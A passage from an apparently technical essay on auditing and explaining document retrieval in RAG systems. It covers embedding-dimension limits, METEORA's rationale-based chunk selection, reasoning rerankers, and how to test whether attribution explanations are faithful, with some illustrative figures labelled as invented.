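Bangachev and colleagues also repeated the experiment without text. With the contrastive loss that Weller and colleagues had used, the number of dimensions needed again rose with the number of documents. With a different loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no decision, about five dimensions were enough to separate all pairs, almost regardless of the number of documents. The rising trend evidently came from the training method. They haven't shown that changing the loss would improve a retriever that works from text.

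### When the right query embedding exists but the model can't find it

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT with real sentences. Its 50,000 documents describe what people like, and its 1,000 queries are as simple as "Who likes apples?" Each query has two right answers from a group of 46 documents. Almost every pair in that group answers some query. In 2025, the best single-vector model they tried returned only 19% of the right documents in its first 100 results, while BM25 returned 94%. On a version with only the 46 documents, BM25's score fell by almost 90% when they replaced the liked things with synonyms, so its success depended on matching exact words.

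Geometry doesn't seem to explain why models miss documents in LIMIT. In the experiment without text, 12 dimensions were enough for all pairs of 46 documents, and the models that failed had up to 4,096. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) examined the query embeddings instead. They kept the document embeddings fixed and, for each query, searched by computer for the query embedding that would rank the right documents highest. They then compared the results with those from the model's own query embeddings.

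On nearly all of the 20 datasets tested, there were query embeddings that would have found at least 95% of the right documents, even when a small, old model had embedded the documents. The models' own query embeddings rarely found more than half, and often found less than a quarter. Further training made the models very good at the training queries but not at new ones. On BRIGHT, a version of Qwen3-Embedding-4B found 98% of the right documents for training queries and 25% for new ones.

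The 95% is a generous upper limit, because the query embeddings were chosen using the correct answers. If a query has only one right document and all embeddings have length 1, the limit is always 100%, since using the document's own embedding as the query embedding gives a cosine of 1, the highest possible. The result shows that the embedding space has enough room, but not that the document embeddings are well arranged within it.

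Wikum and colleagues also report newer LIMIT scores. After training on some of LIMIT's queries, Qwen3-Embedding-4B found 6.8% of the right documents for the other queries, counting only its first two results. A late-interaction model in the style of ColBERT, which can match "apples" in the query directly to "apples" in the document, found 99.8%.

Their paper also proves that learning can be the real barrier. It constructs a retrieval task that a small neural network could solve perfectly. Any learner that uses only averages over its training data, as common training methods roughly do, would need exponentially many of these averages to beat random guessing. In the task, changing one keyword in a query completely changes the right answer, which is rarely true of ordinary language. The proof leaves open whether this barrier explains the poor results on real datasets.

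### What an auditor can conclude

If a system keeps missing a document that answers the questions asked, having too few embedding dimensions is an unlikely cause. When embeddings are normalized to length 1, every document without an exact duplicate ranks first for some query embedding. Having too few dimensions can make it impossible to retrieve certain combinations of documents together, so it is a more plausible cause when questions need several documents at once and the system regularly finds some but not the others.

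More likely causes are a fault in the pipeline, a text that is long or uses different words from the people who search for it, and a model that hasn't learned to connect the text with their searches. The omission alone doesn't show which cause is responsible. An auditor can narrow down the causes by checking whether the missed documents have something in common.

A small audit needs no access to the model:

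1. Choose the groups to compare, such as documents for employees and for contractors, and draw a random sample from each. Draw it from the original files. A sample from the index can't include a document that never got into it.
2. Write about five queries that each document should answer. The writers should know the subject but not have the text in front of them, or they will reuse its words, as probably happened with SQuAD. A second person should confirm that the document answers each query and note any other document that answers it equally well.
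3. Run every query through the live system with its usual settings. Count a hit if any chunk of the document, or of an equally good one, reaches the generator.
4. Compare the groups' hit rates, then check whether another difference between them, such as length, explains the gap.

Suppose an auditor samples 60 documents from each group and writes five queries for each document. These results are invented:

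| | Employees' documents | Contractors' documents |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 205 of 225 (91%) | 68 of 75 (91%) |
| Long | 41 of 75 (55%) | 115 of 225 (51%) |
| All | 246 of 300 (82%) | 183 of 300 (61%) |

The gap between the groups is 21 percentage points. If all 600 queries were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way. But queries about the same document tend to succeed or fail together, which widens the margin by a factor of

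√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of queries per document and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 5 and a correlation of 0.4, the factor is 1.6 and the margin is about 11 points, so the gap is still too large to be chance. Adding documents would narrow the margin more than adding queries for the same ones.

Among documents of similar length, the gap almost disappears, so contractors' documents do worse mainly because most of them are long. Contractors get worse answers either way, but the cause affects which fix is likely to work. Rewriting their policies to mention contractors more often would probably achieve little, but cutting long documents into better chunks might help both groups.

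Before recommending that long documents be split differently, the auditor should trace a handful of the misses through the pipeline to check that they come from low retriever scores and not, say, a length limit in the prompt. The auditor should then apply the method of paired documents by splitting some of the long documents differently, without changing their wording, and running the same queries again. If the hit rate rises, the auditor should repeat the comparison with new queries, because an engineer who has tried several chunk sizes on the old queries may have found one that suits only those queries.

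## Selecting documents by written reasons

The methods described so far reconstruct the reasons for a selection after the retriever has made it, and they can get those reasons wrong. Another approach is to use the reasons to make the selection. Late-interaction retrievers do this with word matches, and question-based embeddings do it with yes/no answers, but neither produces a written reason like one a lawyer would give.

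In *Ranking Free RAG*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2026) propose METEORA, a system in which a language model first writes instructions, called rationales, for what to look for. The system then compares the chunks with these rationales instead of with the user's question.

### How METEORA chooses chunks

METEORA takes the place of the reranker, after an earlier step has narrowed the corpus to some documents and cut them into chunks. It works in five steps:

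1. A language model with 8 billion parameters receives only the question and writes several rationales. When the question was which law governs a contract, one rationale was to look for provisions on jurisdiction, "especially under dispute resolution or choice of law clauses".
2. The system embeds the rationales and the chunks. For each rationale, it selects the chunk with the highest cosine similarity. Two rationales may lead to the same chunk.
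3. It averages the rationales' embeddings, ranks all the chunks by their similarity to the average, and selects those above the first unusually large drop in score.
4. It can also add the chunks just before and after each selected one, in case chunking split a passage.
5. A verifier, which is the same kind of language model, reads each chunk along with the question and the rationales. It removes a chunk only if it is more than 90% confident that the chunk contains a factual error, contradicts an earlier chunk or fails to meet the rationales.

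The cutoff in step 3 replaces the fixed k of top-k. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores from highest to lowest, each drop is Δᵢ = sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁, and the system computes

zᵢ = (Δᵢ − average drop) / standard deviation of the drops

Suppose the scores are 0.82, 0.80, 0.79, 0.65, 0.63, 0.62 and 0.60. The drop of 0.14 after the third chunk is 2.2 standard deviations above the average drop, so the system would probably keep three chunks. Someone has to decide how large a drop counts as unusual. If none is large enough, the system cuts the list where the size of the drops changes most.

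Saxena and colleagues train the model that writes the rationales by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of a better and a worse text. For a question whose correct chunk they know, they generate several rationales. One that leads to the correct chunk counts as better (r⁺), and one that leads to another chunk counts as worse (r⁻). Training minimises

loss = −log σ( β × [ log (π(r⁺) / π₀(r⁺)) − log (π(r⁻) / π₀(r⁻)) ] )

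where π is the probability that the model gives a rationale, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preferences count. The loss falls as the better rationale becomes more likely relative to the worse one. During training the model also receives a chunk, but in use it has only the question. Nobody judges whether the rationales make sense, so training also rewards a rationale that finds the right chunk for an odd reason.

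### The case for writing the reasons first

In the parental-leave example, a retriever with k = 1 selected only chunk A, on employees. Suppose METEORA's model writes two rationales with the embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The similarities are then:

| Rationale | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find how long parental leave lasts | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.80 | A |
| Find the rules for contractors | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0 | B |

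The generator now gets both chunks, and B's selection is easy to explain. The original query combined the two subjects in one embedding, but each rationale covers only one subject, so it can retrieve the chunk about that subject.

The model writes the rationales before it reads any chunk, so it can't invent one to justify a choice the system has already made. The rationales also affect the selection, because the system compares their embeddings with the chunks. In this respect they resemble an agent's queries.

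A reader can also challenge the rationales. In the deposit case, the lawyer didn't know about the ruling in Cole. But if the rationales mentioned deposits and early departures and left out damp, she could notice the gap, add a rationale about damp and run the search again. The methods for breaking down a score don't give her such a direct way to find what she has missed.

The verifier also provides reasons for leaving chunks out by recording a summary of each chunk and the type of fault it found. When Saxena and colleagues planted false passages in the documents, METEORA detected them with F1 scores between 0.33 and 0.51 (F1 combines the share of false passages found with the share of flags that were right). This detection is far from reliable, but a simpler check based on how unusual the text looked scored between 0.06 and 0.15.

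### What the tests found

Saxena and colleagues compared METEORA with eight other methods on six sets of questions. They let the other methods select as many chunks as METEORA did on average. Recall is the share of the relevant chunks that a method selected. The last column shows how many chunks SBERT, a standard dense method, needed to reach a similar recall, as a multiple of the number METEORA selected.

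| Dataset | Documents | Best other recall | METEORA recall | Chunks SBERT needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER | Research papers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.88× |
| ContractNLI | Confidentiality agreements | 0.92 | 1.00 | 21.33× |
| FinQA | Financial reports | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90× |
| PrivacyQA | Privacy policies | 0.89 | 0.98 | 2.00× |
| CUAD | Contracts | 0.78 | 0.93 | 2.33× |
| MAUD | Merger agreements | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1.46× |
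| Average | | 0.82 | 0.93 | 4.98× |

(The 0.82 is for the single method with the best average, a reranker called BGE.)

Recall improves substantially, especially on the merger agreements, which average about 351,000 tokens. Much of the improvement doesn't depend on DPO training, since METEORA's average recall was 0.88 without it.

METEORA's precision, the share of selected chunks that are relevant, was 0.19, the same as the best of the other methods. It rose to 0.23 when METEORA left out the neighbouring chunks, but recall then fell to 0.89. Comparing 0.23 with 0.19 also overstates METEORA's advantage, because the other methods apparently still had to select the larger number of chunks. Even so, finding more of the relevant chunks with a shorter list is a good result.

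The claim that METEORA needs 80% less evidence is weaker. It rests on the average of 4.98 in the last column, and most of that comes from the figure of 21.33 for ContractNLI. The other five datasets average 1.7, a saving of about 40%. The 21.33 also looks like it was capped by the test. METEORA selected three chunks per question on that dataset, and 21.33 times three is 64, the largest number of chunks Saxena and colleagues tried. All four methods in their comparison have the same figure. METEORA's recall was 1.00, so another method could match it only by finding every relevant chunk.

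The tests also can't show that the gain came from the reasons. METEORA searches with several texts, while the other methods use only the original question. Searching with ten different wordings of the question might have closed some of the gap. The new cutoff may not have mattered much either. With smaller chunks, step 2 plus neighbouring chunks gave the same figures as the full system in nine of ten comparisons, if the labels in that table are right.

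### What a rationale leaves unexplained

METEORA can report which rationale led to a chunk, but it still matches the two by cosine similarity. Its only explanation for why one chunk matched a rationale better than another is their two similarity scores. This leaves all the difficulties of explaining a similarity score, including the weak handling of negation.

One of the failures that Saxena and colleagues publish illustrates the problem. The question was whether a contract caps liability, and one rationale was to search for phrases like "shall not exceed". The right clause contains those words, but the paper lists it as not selected. The rationale was nearly perfect, so the fault must lie in the matching or a later step, and reading the rationale doesn't help locate the fault. The case is a little unclear because the generated answer quotes part of the clause, which may have reached the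 generator in another chunk.

METEORA adds neighbouring chunks because of their position in the document, so they have no rationale. Even without neighbours, the precision of 0.23 means that about three-quarters of the selected chunks were irrelevant according to the datasets' labels, though all of them had matched a rationale or the average of the rationales. A sensible rationale is therefore weak evidence that the chunk selected with it is relevant.

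The paper also argues mathematically that DPO leads to the right selections. That argument concerns a model that chooses a chunk and writes a rationale together, but METEORA uses the model only to write rationales and chooses chunks by cosine similarity.

Saxena and colleagues tested whether people understood the system by giving four annotators 100 examples. Each contained a query, a chunk, the rationales as instructions for flagging chunks, and the verifier's flags. The annotators judged whether someone following the instructions would correctly identify the chunk as poisoned or problematic. Their answers agreed with the truth 86% of the time, with an average confidence of 3.64 out of 5. This is some evidence that people can use the instructions to spot a bad chunk. The annotators weren't asked why the system had selected one chunk over another, so the test doesn't show that the rationales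 helped anyone understand that.

### Rerankers that reason before they rank

Reasoning rerankers also write reasons, but they do so after reading the candidates. Some judge one chunk at a time. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) describes one of these, Rank1, which learned from 635,000 examples of another model's reasoning. Rank1 writes its reasoning about a chunk, then "true" or "false". The chunk's score comes from the probability of "true".

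Others, called listwise rerankers, read many chunks together. The prompt in *ReasonRank* (2025) contains a numbered list of passages and an instruction to reason first, then write the numbers in order of relevance. *REARANK* (2025) describes a similar model that analyses each passage separately before ranking them. The reasoning these models write comes much closer than METEORA's rationales to answering "Why A rather than B?", because both documents are in the model's input.

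Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026), in *Re3Rank*, compared several rerankers on nine datasets, each time with the same 50 candidates. These are some of the average NDCG@10 scores, multiplied by 100:

| Reranker | Writes out its reasoning | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (retriever's order) | | 70.3 |
| REARANK, 7B | Yes | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-Reranker, 8B | No | 74.0 |
| ReasonRank, 7B | Yes | 76.0 |
| ReasonRank, 32B | Yes | 78.3 |
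| QRRanker, 4B | No | 79.1 |
| Re3Rank, 4B | Yes | 82.2 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | Not in its answer | 84.9 |

A model doesn't need to write out its reasoning to rank documents well, since the small QRRanker outperformed ReasonRank, which is eight times its size. The best result came from a large reasoning model, GPT-6.1-sol, and *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) also found that reranking generally improves with a model's reasoning ability. But the prompt for GPT-6.1-sol asked only for ten numbers, so its answer wouldn't give a reader any reasons.

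These rerankers differ in too many ways to show what the written reasoning contributes. Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, made a fairer comparison by training rerankers on the same judgments with and without written reasoning. The versions without it ranked better at all three model sizes, by 3.7 to 5.3 points on MS MARCO and by 1.0 to 3.4 points on BRIGHT. When they switched off the reasoning in their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, its scores rose by 1.4 points on MS MARCO and 3.0 on BRIGHT. Switching it off in the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, lowered the BRIGHT score by 4.0 points, so written reasoning can help a weak model with hard questions.

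Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, found a similar gap in models of up to 32 billion parameters. They tried to close it with reinforcement learning, finer relevance grades and a separate scoring model. Reinforcement learning made the reasoning model about as good as the non-reasoning one at telling relevant chunks from irrelevant ones, but its rankings remained 0.3 to 3.7 points worse. Both studies tested only rerankers that judge one chunk at a time, so the result may not hold for listwise rerankers.

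### Whether the written reasoning determines the order

*RFEval* (2026) calls a model's reasoning faithful if it is consistent with the answer and if changing the reasoning can change the outcome. Both conditions are useful for rerankers, and the evidence on each is mixed.

Jedidi and colleagues give an example of a score that is inconsistent with the model's written reasoning. The query was how to help a jammed finger, and the passage mostly compared jammed fingers with broken ones. The model described the passage as "somewhat relevant", treated that as enough, and ended with "true", for a score of 0.999. The version trained without reasoning gave the same passage 0.374, which fits "somewhat relevant" much better.

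Such extreme scores were typical. On one set of queries, the reasoning model scored 29% of the candidates above 0.9 and almost none between 0.1 and 0.9. With 100 candidates per query, the first ten places are therefore filled from about 29 chunks with nearly equal scores. The written reasoning may explain why each of these chunks got a "true", but their order depends on tiny differences in probability that the reasoning doesn't explain.

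Chen and colleagues found more direct evidence that a model's text doesn't always reflect its ranking. They trained a model to write its verdict, then its reasoning, and then the verdict again. The two verdicts were always the same, but writing the reasoning changed the ranking. On the same set of queries, ranking by the probability behind the first verdict gave an NDCG@10 of 72.7, while ranking by the probability behind the second gave 68.2. Since the first ranking was better, the model evidently had information about the documents' relevance that its text didn't preserve.

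Yan and colleagues tested a system in which one model writes the reasoning and a separate model scores the candidate chunks. The scoring model reads the question, the chunks and the reasoning, and each chunk's score depends on how much attention the model gives it while processing the reasoning. Attention is the weight that a language model gives to earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Yan and colleagues kept the scoring model fixed and replaced the reasoning with other texts. The last column gives the share of relevant chunks that ranked in the top three.

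| Text given to the scoring model | In the first three |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 76.7% |
| The question, repeated to the same length | 75.6% |
| "Let me look through the retrieved chunks.", repeated | 74.5% |
| Reasoning about a different question | 70.8% |
| No reranking | 62.1% |

Reasoning about the wrong question made the rankings considerably worse, so the content of the reasoning does affect the order. But with a meaningless sentence in its place, the reranker kept 12.4 of the 14.6 points it had gained over the retriever. Yan and colleagues explain that the scoring model has already processed the question and the candidates by the time it reaches this sentence, so it can rank them without relying much on the text. The reasoning therefore shows a reader only a small part of what produced the ranking. Yan and colleagues also warn that the reasoning is not guaranteed to be readable,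 because the training rewarded only good rankings.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, on tasks other than document selection, models' explanations of their own decisions help to predict their behaviour on average. About 7% of the explanations from the most capable models were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong, compared with about 15% for two small models. However, *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites studies in which models' written reasoning omitted hints that had affected their answers, and others in which readers relied too much on wrong explanations. The same caution applies to a reranker's reasons, because they are often informative but a reader can't tell from the text alone which ones to believe.

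### Paying for reasons on every query or only on request

A system that selects documents by written reasons has to generate those reasons for every query, even if nobody reads them. A company using a standard retriever can wait to produce an explanation until somebody disputes a selection.

Yan and colleagues report that their reranker took 0.81 seconds per query, against 0.28 for QRRanker, which has the same underlying model but generates no text. For 10,000 queries a day, the extra half-second adds up to nearly an hour and a half of computing. BiLRP needed two minutes per table of word pairs on an old graphics card, so in the same time an engineer could compare about 22 disputed pairs of chunks, at two tables per pair. If fewer than about 22 people ask for reasons each day, explaining the standard retriever's choices afterwards takes less computing time. This comparison is rough because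 the hardware was very different, and it leaves out that the extra half-second also improves the ranking.

METEORA was faster overall than the methods it replaced, taking 2.9 seconds per question compared with 4.0 for SBERT. The verifier took 1.1 of the 2.9 seconds. The time saved came from the generator, which read about 12,000 tokens instead of 37,000. If SBERT had passed on as little text, it would probably have been faster than METEORA, because it doesn't write rationales.

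A listwise reranker often works through a long list of candidates in overlapping batches, and *QReason* (2026) found that it writes nearly the same analysis of the query for each batch. To reduce the amount of text generated, *QReason* writes that analysis once and gives it to a reranker that doesn't reason. The text then no longer discusses the documents, so, like METEORA's rationales, it can't explain why one document ranked above another.

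Written reasons help an auditor because anyone can store and read them. A breakdown of a similarity score requires the original model and the right versions of the texts, which the company may not have years later. A reranker that judges candidates separately also leaves a reason for each one it rejected. In the taxi example, the engineer could have read why the reranker placed the memo ninth. But she would still have had to check that reason, perhaps by editing the memo and running the reranker again. She also couldn't have replaced the reranker with a simple rule and tested that instead. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) found that the rankings of language models agreed only weakly with BM25's and that no single interpretable policy described them all.

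Quotations are easier to check than reasoning, because a reader can find them in the document. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) asked language models to copy out the relevant parts of Wikipedia articles, then compared these with the parts people had already marked. The models and the people often disagreed, particularly when only a short passage in a long article was relevant. A system may therefore select the right document but quote the wrong part of it.

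Written rationales suit searches where people will read and act on them. Patent searchers and lawyers, for example, run relatively few searches, work with long documents, and can tell when a rationale is missing. A reasoning reranker makes sense if it improves the ranking on the company's own queries, and its text is then a useful starting point for an investigation. Explaining selections afterwards is better for a busy service with few disputes, or for a company that must explain selections its current retriever has already made.

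A company can also combine the two approaches. METEORA matches rationales to chunks by cosine similarity, so an engineer could analyze each match with a table of word pairs or a sparse autoencoder. For the liability question, the rationale would show that the system searched for "shall not exceed", and the table could show which words made another clause score higher.

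## Testing whether an explanation is accurate and useful

A rationale or a table of word matches can seem right and still misdescribe the retriever. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility, which is how far an explanation convinces a reader, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes the system. They argue that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement. An auditor should therefore start with tests that can be calculated, and only then ask colleagues whether the explanation makes sense. This order takes less effort because explanations that fail the early tests aren't worth showing to people.

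### Whether the parts add up

An explanation that divides a score among words or concepts should account for all of it. In the deposit case, Archer's parts of 0.40, 0.34 and 0.06 add up to its score of 0.80. Many methods instead divide the difference between the real text's score and a neutral text's. Randl and colleagues propose this ratio as a measure of an explanation's quality:

sum of the parts / (score of the real text − score of the neutral text)

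A ratio of 1 means the explanation accounts for the whole difference. If the ratio is 0.7, the explanation leaves 30% of the difference unassigned, and readers should be told. The check takes seconds and catches programming errors, omitted features and interpolation with too few steps.

Weights that add up to a document's score aren't necessarily the right weights. An explanation that gave the deposit, leaving early and damp a third of Archer's score each would also add up to 0.80. As Randl and colleagues note, one can rescale any list of weights to the right total, so the auditor should check the weights before any rescaling.

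### What attribution methods can't guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that even when an explanation's parts add up correctly, it may give no information about how the model behaves. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its parts add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's part depends only on that feature's function. Two of the most common methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. SHAP is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients averages derivatives, as integrated Jacobians do.

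In an invented example, two retrievers score a document only by how much of it concerns contractors, on a scale from 0 to 1. The neutral text is at 0 and the document is at 0.5.

| Share about contractors | Retriever 1 | Retriever 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral text) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 (the document) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

Because there is only one feature, a complete method must attribute the whole difference of 0.40 to it for both retrievers. Increasing the feature from 0.5 to 0.7 would raise the score by 0.16 with the first retriever but lower it by 0.20 with the second, so an author who took the attribution as advice to write more about contractors could lower the document's score.

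The theorem concerns anyone who uses such an attribution to decide between two accounts of how the model behaves near a given input, for example whether its output rises or falls. It states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour that is there, and specificity is the probability of correctly ruling out one that isn't. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The proof works by constructing two models that differ in exactly the behaviour in question but get the same attribution. It needs a class of models rich enough to contain both, and ordinary neural networks qualify.

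This result describes the worst case over all models in the class, so trained models may behave better. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well attribution methods predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Plain derivatives and LIME, the method behind EXS, did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images.

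None of these models was a retriever, but the same warning applies to the row totals in an exact integrated-Jacobians table, because those totals are the Integrated Gradients attributions for the query with the chunk held fixed. The totals divide up the score correctly, but a reader can't infer from them what an edit would do.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. They calculate that, for ten features, roughly 20,000 runs would detect a small sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. An auditor needs far fewer runs to check only whether one particular edit reverses the order of two documents.

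### Removing the cited reason

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines the two standard measures that test an explanation by removing parts of the input. Comprehensiveness is whether the model's prediction changes without the parts that the explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency is whether the prediction stays the same when the model receives only those parts. For a contrastive question, the prediction is which of the two documents ranks higher.

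Suppose an auditor collects 200 pairs in which the retriever ranked A above B, and the explanation cites one feature as A's main advantage. She removes that feature from A, computes the scores again and notes whether B now ranks higher. Then she restores A and does the same with a randomly chosen feature of similar strength. The results are invented:

| | Random feature reverses the order | Random feature doesn't | Total |
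|---|---|---|---|
| Cited feature reverses the order | 25 | 95 | 120 |
| Cited feature doesn't | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

Removing the cited feature reverses 60% of the pairs, but that figure alone would flatter the explanation, because removing almost anything relevant from A lowers its score. The random feature reverses 15%, so the excess is 45 percentage points. The margin of error depends on the pairs in which only one of the two removals worked:

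1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With b = 95, c = 5 and n = 200, it is about 8 points either way.

The other 80 pairs remain unexplained. In five of them, the explanation looks wrong, because the random feature decided the order and the cited one didn't. The remaining 75 are harder to judge. A may have had two advantages, each large enough to keep it ahead, in which case removing both should reverse the order. Or the real reason may not be on the list of features.

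The result also depends on which document pairs the auditor picks. Almost any removal can reverse a score gap of 0.01, but very few can reverse a gap of 0.2, so she should report results for narrow and wide gaps separately.

The random feature has to be comparable to the one the explanation identifies. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes a biomedical abstract in which the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest included many repetitions of the same few words. A random 20% was more varied and did about as well on a measure of comprehensiveness (0.853 against 0.813). *RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) avoids this by treating all occurrences of a word as one feature and deleting them together.

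The choice of measure can change which explanation method scores best. One method might reverse the order of many close pairs with small changes in score, while another causes large score drops that seldom change the order. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces such conflicts to three choices: which comparisons to make, how to assess each one, and how to combine the results. Settling all three before running the test keeps an auditor from picking the measure that suits the result.

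The most serious objection to removal is that it creates inputs unlike those the retriever was trained on. If someone deletes "contractors" from "Contractors get no parental leave", the score may fall partly because the remaining text is odd. Similarly, an edited embedding may not correspond to any possible text. In *RankingSHAP*, Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024) point out that one can't simply erase a feature, and they instead replace its value with values from other real examples. With text, an auditor can replace the cited sentence with one from the same corpus on another subject. The result reads more naturally, but the new sentence can also affect the score.

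Randl and colleagues removed words only from documents, because their queries averaged about six words and deleting one can distort the meaning even if it barely affected the score. They used this test to choose the neutral text for Integrated Gradients on two dense retrievers, with 200 queries and five passages for each. The figures measure the area enclosed by the curves of scores as words are removed, and higher is better.

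| Neutral text made of | DRAGON | Arctic Embed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for unknown words | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Tokens for masked words | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Zeros | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Padding | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The original Integrated Gradients paper recommended padding as the neutral text, but padding was clearly worse than the tokens for unknown words. *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (2025) uses padding, as do Möller and colleagues for integrated Jacobians, so their explanations might improve with a different neutral text.

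An auditor can avoid strange inputs by testing the method on a model when she already knows how it works. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* does this with a hand-programmed similarity model, and BiLRP came closer to the known answer than three simpler methods. Heuss and colleagues propose a harder case with two systems for ranking job applicants. Both use the applicant's university, but one only adjusts grades for differences in marking while the other favours some universities outright. A list of the most important features could be the same for both. Passing such a test shows that a method can identify a simple factor, but it is weaker evidence that the method works on a real retriever, where thousands of factors interact.

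### Whether a random explanation would do as well

The random feature in the audit comes from the same SAE as the cited one, so it tests whether the explanation picks the right feature from the list but provides little evidence about whether the list itself is good. To test the list, the auditor needs a random or untrained version of the whole method.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built such versions by fixing or restricting some of an SAE's parameters at random values. They used SAEs trained on the inside of language models and compared them on the usual tests:

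| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting from a feature's description when it is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognising a known concept, such as a profession, from a feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact about a subject and leaving others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance, so a good description doesn't show that training found the model's own concepts.

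These versions were only partly random, however. The strongest kept each feature's direction within a cosine of 0.8 of its random starting point, which still let training supply up to 36% of the direction's squared length. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. They call their results a critique of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

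They also made artificial data from 3,200 known features and counted how many an SAE recovered. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9%, although they explained 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth, TopK, which Bouchacourt and Brison used for medical searches, recovered 43%. All four designs mostly recovered the common features. If the same is true of retrievers, an SAE would be least reliable for the rare diseases and unusual contract terms that people often search for.

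These experiments did not use a retriever, so an auditor should repeat the comparison on her own embeddings. Suppose the trained SAE reversed 120 of the 200 pairs in the audit and a partly random SAE reversed 110. Removing the trained SAE's features would still affect the ranking, but the auditor would have little reason to call those features the retriever's concepts, because nearly random directions did almost as well.

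For explanations made of words, Chowdhury and colleagues provide a random baseline. They explained several rankers on 250 queries from each of two collections. From each explanation's seven most important words they built a new ranking, then compared it with the original by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. These are the results for a BERT reranker on MS MARCO:

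| Explanation | 10 documents | 100 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| EXS | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| RankLIME | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| RankSHAP | 0.59 | 0.39 |

A tau of 0.59 means that about 80% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 56% for random weights. With 100 documents, RankSHAP ordered about 70% of pairs correctly. All four methods provide real information, but even the best leaves many pairs in the wrong order. Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself. For BM25, whose scores are simple sums over words, RankSHAP reached a tau of only 0.63, probably because the new ranking doesn't account for how often each word occurs.

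A finding can be hard to interpret without a baseline. Randl and colleagues conclude that dense retrievers still rely strongly on matching keywords, partly because between 30% (Arctic Embed 2) and 99% (DRAGON) of query words were among the more important half of the document's tokens. A random ordering would put about half of the query words that occur in a document in that top half, so the 99% is striking, but the 30% is weak evidence of keyword matching.

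### When methods disagree

Explanation methods often give different reasons for the same selection, in which case at least one of them may be wrong. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. In its online study, 86% of responses showed people either using an arbitrary rule, such as trusting their favourite method, or not knowing what to do.

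*Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (Rahimi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment with DeepSHAP, which explains a document's search score by comparing the document with a reference document. The explanations depended heavily on which of five kinds of reference document the researchers chose, and they differed significantly from those of EXS, another explanation method.

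Explanation methods sometimes only appear to disagree. Heuss and colleagues attribute this to vague definitions of an "important" feature, which let each method measure something different. In the parental-leave example, "contractors" supplied most of chunk B's score, but erasing it left the score the same. A method that divides up the score would rank "contractors" first, a method that removes features would rank it last, and both would be correct under their own definitions of importance.

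Other disagreements are unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If "parental" nearly always comes before "leave", two equally accurate retrievers may rely on different words of the pair. A ranking that stays the same for both retrievers must then be wrong for one of them or leave the two words unranked. When a company retrains its retriever, faithful explanations may therefore change even though the search results hardly do. The practical answer is to treat such words as one unit, as the table of word pairs did with "parental leave".

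Agreement between explanation methods is more informative when the methods are more independent. Opitz and colleagues explain that BiLRP and integrated Jacobians build their tables in very similar ways, so the two may share a mistake. Agreement between a word-pair table and a search for counterfactual edits on the same sentence would be better evidence.

The auditor also needs to know how much agreement to expect by chance. If two methods each pick five words at random from a 100-word chunk, they will share 0.25 words on average, so sharing three would be very unlikely by chance. But if both methods tend to pick nouns, they will share more than 0.25 words on average even if neither is right.

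### Predicting a selection

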